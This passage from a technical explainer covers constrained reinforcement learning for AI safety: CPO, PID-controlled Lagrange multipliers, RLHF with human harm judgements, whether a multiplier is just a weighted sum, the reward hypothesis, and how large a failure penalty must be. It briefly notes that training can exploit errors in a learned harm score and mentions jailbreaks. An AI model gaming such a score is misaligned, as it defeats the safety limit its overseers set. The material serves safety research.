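Suppose the disk agent starts by always using Cautious and can increase the share of episodes in which it uses Bold by at most 0.1 per update. Each increase of 0.1 adds 0.6 to the average task reward and 0.02 to harm. After five updates, the agent uses Bold half the time, its task reward is 7 and its harm is exactly 0.10. Another increase would break the limit, so the agent stays there. It has reached the best feasible reward without exceeding the limit at any update.

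Real estimates contain errors, and the guarantee allows for them. If the current policy is feasible and the algorithm solves the update exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is about 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. To bring the possible excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, and training would be extremely slow.

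Achiam and colleagues therefore added practical safeguards. The algorithm shortens an update if its estimated cost exceeds the limit. If it can't find an acceptable update, it temporarily stops optimising the task reward and only reduces cost. They also added a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. In their experiments, CPO stayed close to its limits and was steadier than an ordinary multiplier. But *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO often oscillates around the limit with large overshoots, because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit affects an update only when the policy is already close to it.

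Newer work still builds on this step. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same local problem. *CSPO* (2026) lists trust-region methods as one of four main families, alongside penalties, ordinary multipliers and augmented Lagrangians, which extend the Lagrangian with an extra penalty for violations.

### Making the multiplier respond sooner

Stooke and colleagues kept the multiplier but changed how it is updated. They noticed that the usual update adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling fast. By the time cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is at its peak and pushes cost too low. The multiplier then falls for too long, and cost rises above the limit again.

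Their remedy is PID control, a common method in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

If the result is negative, the algorithm uses zero. The designer chooses the K values, which stay fixed. In an invented example, the limit on harm is 0.10, and harm falls from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.12.

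| Harm | Integral part (K_I = 40) | Proportional part (K_P = 100) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 0.16 | 6.4 | 6 | 12.4 |
| 0.12 | 7.2 | 2 | 9.2 |

The integral part alone keeps raising the multiplier while harm falls towards the limit. With the proportional part added, the multiplier starts higher and comes down as harm nears the limit. The derivative part responds only to increases in harm, so it can raise the multiplier before the policy reaches the limit. The integral part is still necessary because the proportional part is zero at the limit, and without a lasting penalty on harm the policy would return to riskier behaviour.

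In tests on simulated robots, proportional control damped most of the oscillations and made the result less sensitive to K_I. But on its own tasks, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning.

Stooke and colleagues also dealt with the scale of the task reward. This scale affects how long RCPO takes to reach its target policy but not the target policy itself, although Tessler and colleagues describe the method as unaffected by scale. If the disk company multiplied all task rewards by 10, the right multiplier would rise from 30 to 300. With the same step size, the agent would exceed the limit for about 75 rounds instead of eight. To fix this, Stooke and colleagues compare how strongly the reward and the cost each push on the policy, then rescale the cost so that the two pushes are equal at a multiplier of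 1. Learning then followed almost the same course whether they divided the rewards by 10 or multiplied them by 10.

### Guarantees when people judge the harm

All these updates depend on how far the policy is from the limit, which comparisons between answers can't measure because they leave the zero point undefined. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore ask evaluators for two kinds of judgement during training. Evaluators compare two stretches of behaviour for helpfulness and for harmlessness, which shows how to improve the policy. They also judge whether a single stretch is harmless, and these answers set the multiplier. If 73% of evaluators say yes, the logistic formula puts that stretch 1 unit inside the limit.

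Their method doesn't fit a reward model or a cost model. They prove that the average shortfall in task reward and the average violation of the limit are both at most a constant times

1/√T + L × √(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

where T is the number of updates, M the number of evaluators per question and H the length of each stretch. The proof assumes Slater's condition and a known formula linking scores to judgements. With T = 10,000, γ = 0.9 and H = 80, the first term is 0.01 and the last about 0.002. With 64 evaluators, the middle term is about 0.25 even before multiplying by L, so human feedback is the main source of error.

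L measures how much a small error in the share of votes can change the inferred score. This effect is largest when nearly all evaluators agree. For the logistic formula and score gaps of up to 10, L is about 22,000, which makes the bound far too loose for working out how many evaluators to hire. The bound does show that the error vanishes as the number of evaluators grows. To keep the whole error shrinking like 1/√T, the number of evaluators per question has to grow slightly faster than the number of updates.

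The method also needs comparisons for every combination of state and action. Liu and colleagues tested it in a simulation with ten states and four actions. With 64 evaluators, even one pair of stretches per combination requires 5,120 comparisons for each update. A language model's state is all the text so far, so collecting comparisons for every state would be impossible. Their other algorithm avoids this requirement by comparing the current policy with a slightly altered copy, but its error bound shrinks more slowly and grows with the number of states and actions.

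The simulated evaluators followed the formula that the proof assumes. Under the first algorithm, violations fell at about the same rate with 16, 64 or 256 evaluators, so the bound was probably too pessimistic for that task. The bound also covers only averages over all updates. The disk agent's training does well by this measure, with an average harm of 0.108 after 100 rounds, even though 54 of the 100 policies were Bold, which causes twice the permitted harm.

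## Is a Lagrangian method only a weighted sum with a better weight?

A Lagrangian method multiplies cost by a number and subtracts the result from the task reward, and so does a weighted sum. A sceptic can therefore say that a multiplier is just a carefully chosen weight. At the disk company's best multiplier of 30, the Lagrangian is

task reward − 30 × harm + 3

and the constant 3 has no effect on which policy scores highest. The company could let the multiplier settle, write a weight of 30 into its reward function and train as usual.

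Sometimes a better weight would be enough. In the earlier variation where Middling earned 8, any weight between 20 and 40 selected it, so a Lagrange multiplier would only have saved the company from searching for a weight.

### The tie at the best weight

With the original figures, Cautious and Bold both score 4 at a weight of 30, and so does every random mixture of the two.

| Share of episodes using Bold | Task reward | Harm | Weighted sum |
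|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.20 | 4 |

The half-and-half mixture is the best the company can allow, but training on the sum gives no reason to prefer it to the other rows. A more precise weight doesn't help, because Bold has the highest sum just below 30 and Cautious has the highest just above it.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls training at the best multiplier "seriously flawed". With an ordinary reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, so if the right weight were enough, every constrained problem would have a deterministic solution. But some have only random solutions. The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice expects to break even whatever she does, so always playing rock looks as good as playing at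 random. But Bob could then switch to paper. In the disk example, an opponent who controls the multiplier would raise it against Bold and lower it against Cautious, and only the half-and-half mixture leaves the opponent nothing to gain. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for treating the constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed multiplier.

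The sceptic has a better case if the company forbids mixing. Strong duality then fails, because Middling's 6 is 1 below the lowest Lagrangian bound, and neither a Lagrangian method nor a fixed weight can find Middling.

### Two rooms and a hub

The tie does not depend on the disk company's numbers. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a monitoring problem with three places, which we can picture as two rooms joined by a hub. From the hub, a robot must move to one of the rooms. From a room, it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the remaining time as possible in the hub. The room requirements are minimums instead of maximums, but the mathematics is the same.

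The robot can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step. It then spends a third of its time in each place. It can't do better, because the rooms together need two thirds of its time.

Suppose a weighted sum gives the robot 1 point for each step in the hub and a fixed number of points for each step in a room.

| Points for room 1 | Points for room 2 | Best behaviour | Result |
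|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Alternate between the hub and room 1 | Never visits room 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Leave a room as soon as possible | Only half its time in the two rooms together |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | Stay in room 1 | Never visits room 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Stay in the first room it enters | Never visits the other room |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | Every policy scores the same |

Only the last row allows the solution, but it also allows the robot to sit in room 1 forever. The correct weights therefore give no information about what the robot should do.

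The same paper proves that every solution of a constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. By strong duality, a solution's reward equals the highest Lagrangian value at that multiplier. Since the solution stays within the limit, its own Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward, so it is a maximiser. But a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not be a solution, because it can reach the same value by earning more reward and breaking the limit. In the disk example, Bold does this with a Lagrangian of 10 − 30 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 7.

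If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, it must be the solution, and the sceptic is right that the method is only a weighted sum with a better weight. But if every solution needs randomness, more than one policy maximises the Lagrangian, because some deterministic policy does too.

### Stopping at the wrong moment

With a moving multiplier, the disk agent met its limit on average only by switching between policies. If the company stops training and deploys the latest policy, it gets Bold after round 100 but Cautious after round 101.

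The robot in the monitoring problem switches in the same way. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a run of its method over 1,000 short periods, in which the policy in room 1 jumped from always leaving to always staying. The robot never spent exactly a third of a period there, although its average over all the periods was a third. A standard method that improves the policy gradually also switched late. In a run of 400,000 periods, the multiplier passed the switching point at about period 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about period 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

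*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests that many algorithms, including RCPO, get the learning speeds backwards by updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only whichever was updated more slowly settled down. The policy kept jumping between extremes when the multiplier was slower, but reached the right mixture, slowly and with some oscillation, when the policy was slower. The essay was written without knowledge of a complete analysis of this approach.

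### Keeping the mixture

One remedy is to save the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. Drawing from rounds 9 to 100 gives the disk agent the half-and-half mixture. Averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step instead can change the amount of harm, as it did in the folder example. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour either, so the developer has to store every copy, which is impractical for a large model.

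Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the tie by changing the game. They treat the task reward as another requirement, and the opponent picks whichever requirement the policy meets by the smallest margin. Suppose the disk company asks for a task reward of at least 7. If the agent uses Bold in a share p of episodes and Cautious in the rest, its margins are

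6p − 3 for task reward and 0.10 − 0.2p for harm.

The first margin is negative when p is below 0.5 and the second is negative when p is above 0.5, so only the half-and-half mixture meets both requirements. The company can find the figure of 7 by trying higher and lower targets. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. Its discounted version also requires that every state be reachable from every other under any policy. The monitoring robot's task does not meet that condition, because the robot can stay in one room forever.

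*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the policy the current multiplier as an extra input. During training, the algorithm tries many multipliers, and one network learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the network stays fixed, but the multiplier keeps changing with the agent's results.

The paper proves that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its task reward is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the measurements in each period are correct on average. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

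The drawback for safety is that the system has to keep measuring harm after deployment. A robot can detect immediately which room it is in, but the disk agent may not find out for weeks that somebody needed a file, and its multiplier would be too low until then.

### Making the last policy settle

A developer who wants to deploy one final policy needs what researchers call last-iterate convergence, which means that the latest policy itself approaches the solution. Suppose the disk agent changes its share p of Bold episodes only a little at a time. Leaving Middling aside, its Lagrangian is

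7 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5) × (λ − 30)

The share of Bold falls when the multiplier is above 30, and the multiplier rises when that share is above 0.5. The two circle the solution, and with ordinary updates the circle slowly widens. Suppose an agent starts with a share of 0.4 and a multiplier of 30, with step sizes of 0.00625 for the share and 40 for the multiplier. After about 320 updates, it swings between almost never and almost always using Bold.

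An optimistic update replaces the current gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the gradient's latest change and bends the path inwards. With the same step sizes, the share of Bold stays within roughly 0.02 of one half after about 320 optimistic updates. *ReLOAD* (2023) shows that making only the policy or only the multiplier optimistic does not guarantee last-iterate convergence.

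Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges under optimistic updates if some policy stays strictly within the limit. Their other method adds a small reward for randomness and a small term in the square of the multiplier, so there is only one balance point. With either method, a developer can ensure that the final policy meets the original limit by training with a slightly tighter one.

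In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) extend optimistic updates to language models. They also assume that some policy stays strictly within the limit and that rewards are bounded. They further assume that the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. If training can choose any distribution over answers, the last policy converges to the solution. For a real network, the theorem guarantees only that the policy gets within some distance of the solution, which depends on estimation errors and the minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, that minimum can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the guarantee may mean little in practice.

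They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety than the ordinary version. But they chose large step sizes to make the ordinary version unstable, and they scored the results with the same learned models they had used in training. They describe the optimistic correction only for the multiplier in this experiment, while the policy used standard PPO-style updates, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the experiment.

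### Does a KL penalty remove the tie?

The KL penalty common in language-model training removes the tie. Each multiplier λ then has only one best policy, which follows the same exp(score/β) rule as in the example of the bizarre answers, with task reward − λ × cost as the score. For example, suppose the disk agent's reference policy chooses Cautious, Middling and Bold equally often.

| β | Harm at a weight of 29 | Harm at 30 | Harm at 31 |
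|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

At a weight of 30, the agent meets the limit exactly. With β = 1, it uses Cautious and Bold in about 42% of episodes each and Middling in the other 16%, and earns a task reward of 6.84. The KL penalty lowers the task reward slightly, but a fixed weight now gives a single policy that meets the limit.

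This is the sceptic's best case, but it requires a precise weight. When β is 0.01, an error of 1 in the weight either doubles the permitted harm or removes nearly all the useful risk. DeepSeek used an even smaller β of 0.001, though the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. The right weight still changes with the task reward and the agent's skill.

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that ordinary multiplier updates will settle either. Li, Ju and Shroff show this with a model that has only two possible answers and may give the unsafe one at most 30% of the time. With β = 0.05, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones reached the solution. The experiment used a multiplier step size of 0.6, and a linear approximation near the solution suggests that ordinary updates would also settle if it were below about 0.24. In this example, optimism may help mainly by allowing larger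 steps.

### Can one reward express a safety limit?

The question of whether a Lagrangian method is only a weighted sum is part of a wider dispute over whether a single reward can express every goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one reward.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, make a different claim in *Reward is enough*, that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and outwit its rivals. Silver and colleagues also argue that many different rewards could produce much the same abilities. If so, we can learn little from an agent's abilities about whether its reward keeps it safe.

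Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive several rewards and keep them separate. They point out that a linear weighting can miss some of the best available compromises. Middling is one of these if the company forbids mixing. They also argue that separate rewards make it easier for people to see which trade-off an agent made and to change it later. These arguments are practical. They acknowledge that using several objectives would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

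Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent sees and does. A reward for each step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

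- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
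- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

A limit on average harm can break independence. The disk company prefers Cautious to Bold, because Bold exceeds the limit. Mixing each of them half and half with Cautious reverses this preference. Cautious mixed with itself is still Cautious, worth 4, but the mixture of Bold and Cautious is worth 7 and has a harm of exactly 0.10, so the company prefers it.

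Continuity can also fail. The company ranks the half-and-half mixture first, Cautious second and Bold last. But adding even a little more Bold to the half-and-half mixture breaks the limit and makes it worse than Cautious, so no mixture of the first and last options is exactly as good as Cautious. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples using a task with four possible histories.

The first four conditions are necessary even for a reward that depends on the whole history of each episode, so such a reward can't rank policies the same way a limit on average harm does.

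One could object that the company's preferences are unreasonable, because if Bold is unacceptable, the company shouldn't accept it in half of all episodes. A fixed weight on harm would satisfy all five conditions, but the company may have no agreed weight, or a regulator may have set the limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. The theorem shows that an average limit and the five conditions can conflict, but it doesn't show which the company should give up.

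Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They prove that, without changing the states, actions, environment or discount, one reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several rewards only if that goal is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold is not equivalent to such a sum, except in trivial cases where the two rewards rank policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy can exceed it.

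The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all the policies in the right order. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to come first, a suitable reward always exists. The disk company could make Middling the best policy by giving a reward of 1 for every action that Middling would take and 0 for any other, but it would have to know in advance that it wanted Middling. Skalse and Abate require the full order because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly. At a weight of 35, for example, Cautious comes first, but Bold, which breaks the limit, ranks above Middling. If training doesn't find Cautious, the reward therefore favours Bold over Middling.

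Some safety rules concern what an agent can still do, such as a rule that it should always be able to return to its starting state. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can write an ordinary reward for such a rule in any one known environment, but no single reward works in every environment unless the rule doesn't really depend on the environment. If the disk company wants its agent to delete only recoverable files, the right reward depends on which backups exist.

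Despite these results, ordinary reinforcement learning can still be useful for constrained problems. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a task and build one if it can. The network that receives the multiplier as an input also learns from a single reward at each step. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't apply to it, because their result requires the states to stay the same and this method adds the multiplier to the state. But the limit affects behaviour only through the rule that updates the multiplier, so a developer who removes that rule after training also removes the limit.

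## When is a penalty in the reward enough?

A single reward can't always express a limit that allows some harm, but a limit of zero is easier to express. For the disk company, Cautious is the best policy that never deletes a needed file, and every weight above 30 selects it. The company therefore only needs a weight that is large enough. Several papers prove that a large enough penalty exists for much larger tasks, and some give a formula for its size.

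### How large the penalty has to be

Several seconds before a car hits a pedestrian, it may already be going too fast to avoid the collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a failure. They assume that the designer can list the failures and that every irrecoverable state leads to one within H steps. An agent that fails stays in the failed state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

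Their lemma compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn the highest reward, r_max, for at most H steps before the penalties begin. After a safe action, it can avoid failure forever, even if it earns only the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The discounted totals are

unsafe action: at most (r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ) / (1 − γ)

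safe action: at least r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action therefore always scores higher if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H is 10. An unsafe action can earn at most 9.6 before the failure and then loses 90.4 × C, so any C above 0.11 is enough. C can be this small because the agent receives the penalty at every step after the failure. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so C has to exceed 1.73 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500.

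The lemma needs only the range of the task reward, so a designer can calculate C without knowing which policy is best. Thomas and colleagues calculated it from the rewards observed so far. Their algorithm also learned to predict the next state and trained on ten-step runs that it predicted, so it could penalise some failures before they happened. On four simulated robots, it earned at least as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures. Those methods included RCPO and a Lagrangian method, but they had no predictive model, which gave the new algorithm an advantage. Comparing the algorithm with a version of itself in which C was zero is a better test of the penalty. The version without the penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often.

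### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in one class of problems, a large penalty for failure does not distort the task. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that failure follows within a fixed time once the agent can no longer avoid it. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy then avoids failure wherever it can, and gets as much reward as any policy that does so. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because a policy that never fails never incurs it.

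The required penalty can still be very large. In one example, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 point per unit of time while it is falling. Rewards lose about 63% of their value with each unit of time, and crossing the shelf takes 5 units. If the fall lasts 1 unit, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4. It must exceed 39 if the fall lasts 3 units and 295 if it lasts 5.

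Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. In the shelf example, a penalty of 2 for going over the edge would be enough no matter how long the fall lasted. The disk company should likewise penalise the deletion of a needed file rather than the complaint that arrives three weeks later.

The result holds only when the limit is zero. If the designer allows some risk, Massiani and colleagues find the same tie that the disk company has at a weight of 30.

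### When failures happen by chance

In most real tasks, even a careful agent sometimes fails. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action leads to failure with probability below p, while an unsafe one leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition becomes

C > (1 − qγᴴ) / (qγᴴ − p)

With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and H = 10, C must exceed about 1.56. But the argument works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so unsafe actions must be clearly riskier than safe ones. With q = 0.11, no penalty satisfies the condition. The earlier agent, which gains √h in task reward by accepting a small harm h, has no clear gap between safe and unsafe actions because it can choose any level of risk.

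Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, use a different definition of safety. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, even if that probability is high. Their formula for a sufficient penalty, which they call the Minmax penalty, is usually

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step, and D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. K, called controllability, is roughly the smallest amount by which changing the policy changes the chance of a safe ending. A less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward, but it raises the chance of incurring the penalty by at least K.

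They illustrate the formula with a task called chain-walk, in which the agent loses 1 point per step. One action usually leads to a halfway state and from there to the goal. The other usually leads straight to an unsafe state, which also ends the episode. Without randomness, the goal takes two steps and the unsafe state takes one, so an agent that loses only 1 point for the unsafe step will choose it. Replacing that 1-point loss with a penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice.

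Now suppose each move goes wrong 40% of the time. The formula gives a penalty of 10, since D is 2 and K is 0.2, but comparing the two policies directly shows that any penalty above about 2.7 is enough. The 2023 version's claim that no smaller penalty makes the best policy safe is therefore wrong in this example. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) corrected this in a revision of *ROSARL*. The revision uses D and K only to bound the smallest sufficient penalty, and proves that estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard. The safest policy in this example counts as safe under their definition, even though it ends in the unsafe state 40% of the time.

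Since D and K are hard to measure, the practical algorithm uses the agent's own estimates of future reward. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates so far. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps this rule and emphasises that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

The 2023 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. The team added the learned penalty to TRPO, another trust-region algorithm, and compared it with CPO, ordinary TRPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Over ten runs each, the other three methods earned more reward but collided fairly often. The penalty greatly reduced collisions, and the robot still learned to reach the goal.

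Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave the two constrained methods a cost limit of zero, which they found worked best for those methods. A limit of zero leaves no slack, so the best multiplier may be infinite. The experiment is good evidence for using penalties when the aim is to avoid failure altogether, but it doesn't test a limit that allows some harm.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

A different kind of penalty can handle limits above zero. A hinge penalty charges nothing while average harm is within the limit, and then charges a fixed weight for each unit of excess. The disk company would maximise

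average task reward − w × max(0, average harm − 0.10)

The table shows the result at a weight of 40 when the agent mixes Bold and Cautious.

| Share of Bold | Harm | Task reward | With a plain penalty | With a hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The plain penalty selects Cautious. At every weight above 30, the hinge penalty selects the half-and-half mixture, which is the best option the company can allow. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

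The threshold of 30 is the best Lagrange multiplier. At that multiplier, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds 7, so a policy whose harm exceeds the limit by x gets a reward of at most 7 + 30x. The hinge penalty subtracts wx, leaving at most 7 − (w − 30)x, which is below 7 whenever w is above 30.

A hinge can even select Middling if the company forbids mixing. The single policies then score 4, 6 and 10 − 0.1w, where w is the weight, so Middling wins at any weight above 40. Neither a plain weight nor a Lagrange multiplier can do this.

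However, a hinge on average harm cannot be computed from a single episode, whose harm is either 0 or 1. If the company applied the hinge to each episode separately, every harmful episode would exceed the limit by 0.9 and lose 0.9 × w. This is equivalent to a plain penalty, and it selects Cautious at any weight above about 33. To keep the benefit of the hinge, the training algorithm must estimate average harm over many episodes and apply the penalty only when that average exceeds the limit. With a hinge, the company therefore doesn't have to adjust a multiplier, but it still has to measure harm separately and state a limit.

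In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this approach for simulated driving, with a weight of 5 and a cost limit of 0.1. The cost counts steps on which the car is speeding, crashing or off the road, depending on the task. They describe the method as surprisingly effective and robust. The hinge needs only its weight, while their Lagrangian method needs a starting value and a learning rate for its multiplier.

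### A fixed hinge for a language model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit et al.) applies its hinge penalty to the average output of its cost model, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe.

Their theorem says that if the reward always lies between −R_max and R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. The argument is short. Let A be the best policy under the hinge penalty and B the best feasible policy. B pays no penalty, so A must score at least as much as B's reward:

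reward(A) − λ × excess(A) ≥ reward(B)

Rearranging gives

excess(A) ≤ (reward(A) − reward(B)) / λ

The numerator can be as large as the reward's full range, 2R_max, so the weight must be at least 2R_max/ε, twice what the theorem states. The theorem's value is correct if rewards run from 0 to R_max.

The difference matters in a small example where a safe answer has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, an unsafe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. For ε = 0.6, the theorem's weight is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Always giving the unsafe answer then scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, which is higher than the safe answer's −1. This exceeds the cost limit by 1, although the theorem guarantees an excess of at most 0.6. At the corrected weight of 3.33, the safe answer scores higher.

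The error is easy to repair, but the corrected bound often gives a larger weight than necessary. The disk company's task rewards have a range of 6, so the bound gives a weight of 600 to keep the excess within 0.01. Any weight above 30 removes the excess completely, by the exact-penalty argument. However, the bound can be calculated from the reward's range alone, without knowing the best multiplier, which the exact-penalty argument requires.

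Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed weight and did not calculate R_max, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model they trained meets the limit. They also state that the limit applies to the average answer, not to each one. In their tests, human evaluators preferred the model's answers to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons (a 70-point Elo lead), for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The result held for ordinary prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparisons don't show how much the hinge contributed.

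### Adding a learned preference score instead

These proofs rely on several assumptions, and a learned preference score violates some of them.

| Assumption | With a learned preference score |
|---|---|
| The developer knows what counts as unsafe | Comparisons don't show where unsafe begins |
| The task reward has known bounds | A test result does, but a learned helpfulness score needs a cap |
| The agent can avoid the harm | This depends on the task, whatever the score |
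| The cost measures harm correctly | The score reflects other qualities too, and training can exploit its errors |
| Training finds the best policy | This is uncertain with any reward |

A sum of the two rewards could be enough if, for every prompt, some harmless answer has a preference score at least m points above every harmful one, which is a strong condition. If the task reward also lies between 0 and 1, any weight above 1/m on the preference score gives that harmless answer a higher total than every harmful answer, even if it fails the task. In the earlier drug-dose example, the gap was 0.8, so a weight above 1.25 would be enough for that pair.

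But the condition has to hold for every answer that might come up in training. If the preference model scores one harmful answer above all the harmless ones, putting more weight on that score only increases the harmful answer's lead.

A large plain penalty can still work when a cost model underestimates harm by enough to make a hinge fail. Suppose the disk company's model again estimates Bold's harm as 0.08 instead of 0.20. A hinge at 0.10 then doesn't penalise Bold at any weight. A plain penalty still rejects Bold at any weight above 75, because 10 − 0.08w is then below 4. Neither penalty helps if the model estimates Bold's harm as zero.

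Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, derive a sufficient penalty based on a learned predictor of failure. They assume that predicted risk rises steadily along every run that ends in failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the weight on predicted risk must exceed about 5.3 if such a run lasts 100 steps, starts at zero risk and counts as dangerous once risk passes 0.5. Their proof also assumes that safe runs receive no penalty. If the predictor wrongly gave a safe route a risk of 0.2 at every step, a weight of 5.3 would subtract more than 1 point per step, which exceeds the maximum task reward.

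More training may not remove such errors. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The estimate of which states are safe then gets worse, which can make the policy less safe again.

*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers harms that nobody has listed in advance. In its setting, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a very large loss, −L. After a long run of high rewards, an unfamiliar scheme that might lead to −L has a lower expected value than continuing as before. If the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes control. This approach replaces a list of unsafe states with general caution about novelty, but it needs a mentor who is actually safe.

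### What a large penalty costs

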